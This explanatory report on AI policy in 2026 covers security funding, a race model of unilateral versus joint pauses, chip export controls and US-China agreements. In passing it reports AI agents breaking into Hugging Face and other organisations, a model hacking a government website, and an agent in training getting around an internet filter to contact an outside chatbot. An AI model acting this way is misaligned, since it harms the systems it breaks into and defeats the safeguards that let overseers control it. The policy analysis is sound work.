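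### Did the Hugging Face breach bring in money?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that provides AI tools and models. The incident looked like an ideal event to focus lawmakers' attention, since Congress already had a relevant bill before it.

That bill would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) shows that a House committee approved it on 25 June, almost four weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. At the committee's meeting, the bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed raising the annual funding to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. The breach therefore doesn't explain the bill or the proposed increase.

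The day after the disclosure, Obernolte told a hearing that the attack showed how urgent CAISI's work was, and repeated that CAISI would need closer to $100 million. But his bill would only authorise the money, which Congress would still have to appropriate. In May the House Appropriations Committee had proposed cutting funding for science agencies, including NIST, by 31 per cent for fiscal year 2027, according to Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026). The matching bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still a draft on 12 November, so Congress had not settled the 2027 budget six weeks into the fiscal year.

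Britain acted faster. Its Budget of 28 October included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents", according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). This is the clearest sign that the year's incidents affected public spending. The funding is harder to attribute to the Hugging Face breach in particular, because Anthropic's models had also caused security incidents during testing, and news emerged in September that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website.

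The PHP flaw is another possible trigger for the package, since it took 32 British government services offline days before the Budget. It may have made the cyber spending easier to defend, but it can't explain the whole package. The government published its plans on 24 October, two days after the worldwide shutdowns, and a biosecurity laboratory takes longer than that to design. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also reports that on 12 October, before the shutdowns, ministers had announced preparations for serious incidents involving autonomous AI.

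The extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute was less a response to any single event. Britain had already given the institute £240 million in 2025, and the technology industry association techUK had asked for more in its pre-Budget submission, as it explains in *Budget Bytes* (2026). The incidents probably helped, but the request already had supporters and an agency ready to spend the money.

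## Would it protect the world if one country slowed its own AI development?

Safety research, testing and defences take time, and a government can give them more time by slowing AI development. But if only one country slows down, the others keep going. The 1978 American ban on CFC aerosols had the same weakness, since factories elsewhere could keep making the chemicals. With AI, the time gained depends mainly on how far ahead the country was when it slowed down.

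### How much time a pause gains

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, American developers have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

Suppose American developers would build a dangerous system in 12 months and Chinese developers, seven months behind, would build one in 19. The table shows what happens if the United States pauses and China continues as before.

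| American pause (months) | American system arrives (month) | Chinese system arrives (month) | Delay to the first system (months) | Who is first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12 | 19 | 0 | United States |
| 5 | 17 | 19 | 5 | United States |
| 7 | 19 | 19 | 7 | Tie |
| 10 | 22 | 19 | 7 | China |
| 24 | 36 | 19 | 7 | China |

If the United States paused AI development, the first dangerous system would be delayed by the length of the pause or the length of the American lead over China, whichever is shorter. At the average lead Epoch has measured, seven months, extending the pause past the seventh month would only put China further ahead. A year-long pause would therefore delay the system by seven months at the average lead, four at the shortest and the full twelve at the longest.

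An American pause might change China's pace. Some of China's progress may depend on copying American work, in which case it would slow down when there was less to copy. If Chinese developers worked at 70 per cent of their usual speed during a ten-month American pause, they would need 22 months instead of 19. The two countries would then finish at the same time, and the world would gain all ten months. But China might also speed up if it saw a chance to take the lead, and the world would then gain less than the table shows.

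A pause by the country that is behind would not delay the first system. If China stopped for a year, the United States would still build its system in 12 months, though its longer lead would give it less reason to hurry.

In May 2026 Epoch AI published another estimate, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, while a closed model is available only through a company's service. This lag is not a measure of the gap between China and the United States. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but Google and OpenAI have released open models too, and the Chinese company Alibaba keeps some of its Qwen models closed.

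The open-model figure is more useful for estimating how soon a capability reaches people no company can supervise. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag for cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026.

All these gaps are uncertain. Epoch AI also put the average difference between open and closed models at 8 points. It reports that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points would be nearly seven months of progress rather than four. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If they understate China's lag by as much, the American lead is closer to a year.

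Other evidence suggests a shorter lead. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced an open model called Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on Moonshot's own list of 35 tests, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose which tests to publish, so these results probably overstate the model's abilities.

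### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to examine how much of its lead a developer will use for safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

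A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. The team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If both choose the same safety level s, the leader wins. The follower could overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its expected gain would then be about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The two are equal when

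s = Δ/e.

If the leader takes more precautions than this, the follower will find it worthwhile to take fewer and overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles the safety level to 0.6 and reduces the chance of disaster to 40 per cent. So a leader can take more precautions without being overtaken if it is further ahead or if its rival is less concerned about losing.

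The table shows the model's results for a few cases, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. A higher μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

| Teams, enmity and μ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
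| 5 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

These are chances of disaster inside the model and are weak evidence of the real chance. The comparisons between them are more useful. Disaster is more likely when there is more enmity between teams, and usually when there are more teams, but less likely when skill matters more. Surprisingly, it is least likely when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to drop its precautions.

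The model partly fits the United States and China. Developers publish models and test scores, so each side has a rough idea of the other's capability, and the last column is probably the closest match. The two governments plainly care who wins, and a global catastrophe would hurt both of them, as the model assumes.

The model also assumes that the race ends with the first powerful AI, but a careless developer that came second could still cause a disaster. It assumes that precautions always slow development, whereas some real ones also make a product easier to sell. There are also more than two teams in the real race. Three American models released between February and April 2026, by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored within half a point of one another on Epoch's index, a gap of about two weeks of progress. An American government that wanted to use the country's lead to take more time on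 safety would first have to stop its own companies from racing each other.

### Spend the lead, stop together or keep going

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI.

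The first two steps could start without China, and the lead-time calculation gives some support for starting them. In a hypothetical case, an American system built without delay has a 12 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each month of extra safety work cuts that chance by one percentage point. A six-month pause halves the risk, and the United States still finishes first. A ten-month pause lets China finish first, perhaps with a system that has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the shorter pause is much better for everyone. If the Chinese system's risk were 4 per cent, the longer pause would be better for the world, though few American officials would agree.

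Nobody knows exactly how long a country's lead in AI is. A government that delayed its AI development by seven months, believing it had a seven-month lead, would accidentally fall behind if the lead were only four months.

An agreed pause avoids this limit. If both countries stop for three years, and no third country catches up, the first dangerous system arrives three years later, however small the lead was. That is a good reason to prefer stopping together, but each government would need to check that the other had stopped, and negotiations might take longer than building the system. In the example above, an agreement reached in month 13 would be too late. Armstrong and his co-authors also suggest that rivals share technology or merge their projects, which would reduce enmity and the number of teams, but the United States and China are far from doing either.

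Some American politicians do not want to wait for an agreement. In November 2026, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, saying this could not wait until 2027, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

President Trump opposes slowing down. In September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. He was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him telling Asian and Pacific leaders in November that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements". He also rejected "any form of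 globalist regulation".

There is a reasonable case against slowing down. If AI speeds up medical research, then during a year's delay some patients will die who would otherwise have been cured. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also argued that a lead in AI was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He has a point, because a stronger American model can find a flaw in American software before a weaker foreign one does.

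But being ahead doesn't prevent an accident with an American system, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company. A lead reduces that danger only if developers use some of it to make their own systems safer. The administration hasn't entirely ruled out precautions. In September six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

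### Slowing the other side

A government can also lengthen its lead by slowing its rivals. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted their export to China. By November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the H200. It could not buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

In the earlier example, China needed 19 months to build a dangerous system. If chip controls made China work a fifth more slowly, it would need almost 24 months, and the American lead would grow from seven months to nearly twelve. If smuggling and other leaks halved the slowdown, China would need 21 months and the lead would be about nine months. Nobody knows the size of the effect, because nobody can observe how fast China would have progressed without the controls.

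US export controls on AI chips have substantial gaps. Chinese companies can rent American chips in other countries without importing any. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, by Singh, cites figures from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, showing that such rentals could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. It also reports a former OpenAI researcher's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models on Blackwell chips.

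On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a rule covering data centres anywhere in the world. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), a data centre needs a licence for its chips if it gives companies from China, or some other restricted countries, access to more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

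The threshold allows for small users but not for building the largest models. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 750 of them would take about seven months to do the 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations that Epoch estimates went into Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026. The same chips would take about seven years to do the calculations for GPT-5, based on a more speculative Epoch estimate.

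Rules also need enforcement. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China. Bessent said four government agencies wanted to blacklist the company, but the Commerce Department had not done so, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*. Megaspeed says it obeys the law.

The controls cost American chipmakers sales, and they give China a reason to make its own chips. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s because it wanted to build up its own supply, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". If he is right, the controls may work for years but weaken as Chinese chips improve. They may also increase enmity in the race model's sense. The November rule came out three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping, when the two governments were trying to cooperate on AI safety.

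Even successful controls only give the leading country time to be cautious. If the United States extends its lead over China by five months and its companies use all five to build more powerful systems, the first dangerous system arrives no later than it would have without the controls.

### What the companies did

AI companies have faced a version of the same choice. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

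Anthropic's new position, which makes pausing depend on having a significant lead, is easy to defend for one company, because a pause by a developer with no lead gains almost no time. But if every company adopts it and the best models are two weeks apart, no company has a significant lead, so none of them pauses.

In August 2026, after its own systems caused the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of the training of its latest models. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. At about the same time, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models breached three organisations during tests.

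OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then stopped other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. It reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in its additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters.

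These episodes show that a developer will sometimes stop before its competitors do. The August pause gave up little, since two weeks is worth about half a point on Epoch's index. Shelving a finished model probably gave up much more. In each case, though, the company was reacting to faults it had already seen in its own systems. Competition weakened Anthropic's old pledge, which was more demanding because it could have required a pause before anything went wrong.

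Restraint is in some ways harder for a government than for a company, and in other ways easier. A company whose AI agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so it may pause to protect itself. A government has less to fear from courts and customers, and falling behind could leave it militarily weaker than a rival, a risk great powers have rarely accepted. But the American government can order all its companies to slow down together, and it has a lead of months, while any one company's lead may be only weeks.

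### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Both countries promised another exchange by the end of November.

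Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing them would be useful even without a slowdown, because a Chinese developer could use a better test to find a dangerous fault in its own system. In the race model, sharing information about capabilities can increase the danger, but sharing safety methods may make precautions easier for everyone to take.

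According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA noted that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a broader remark by Xi, that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

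None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, and Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Contacts between the two armed forces grew during the autumn and included talks on crisis communication and avoiding accidents at sea. A memorandum on preventing accidents was progressing slowly, partly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). In early December Trump and Xi were preparing to meet for the fourth time that year, at the G20 summit in Miami.
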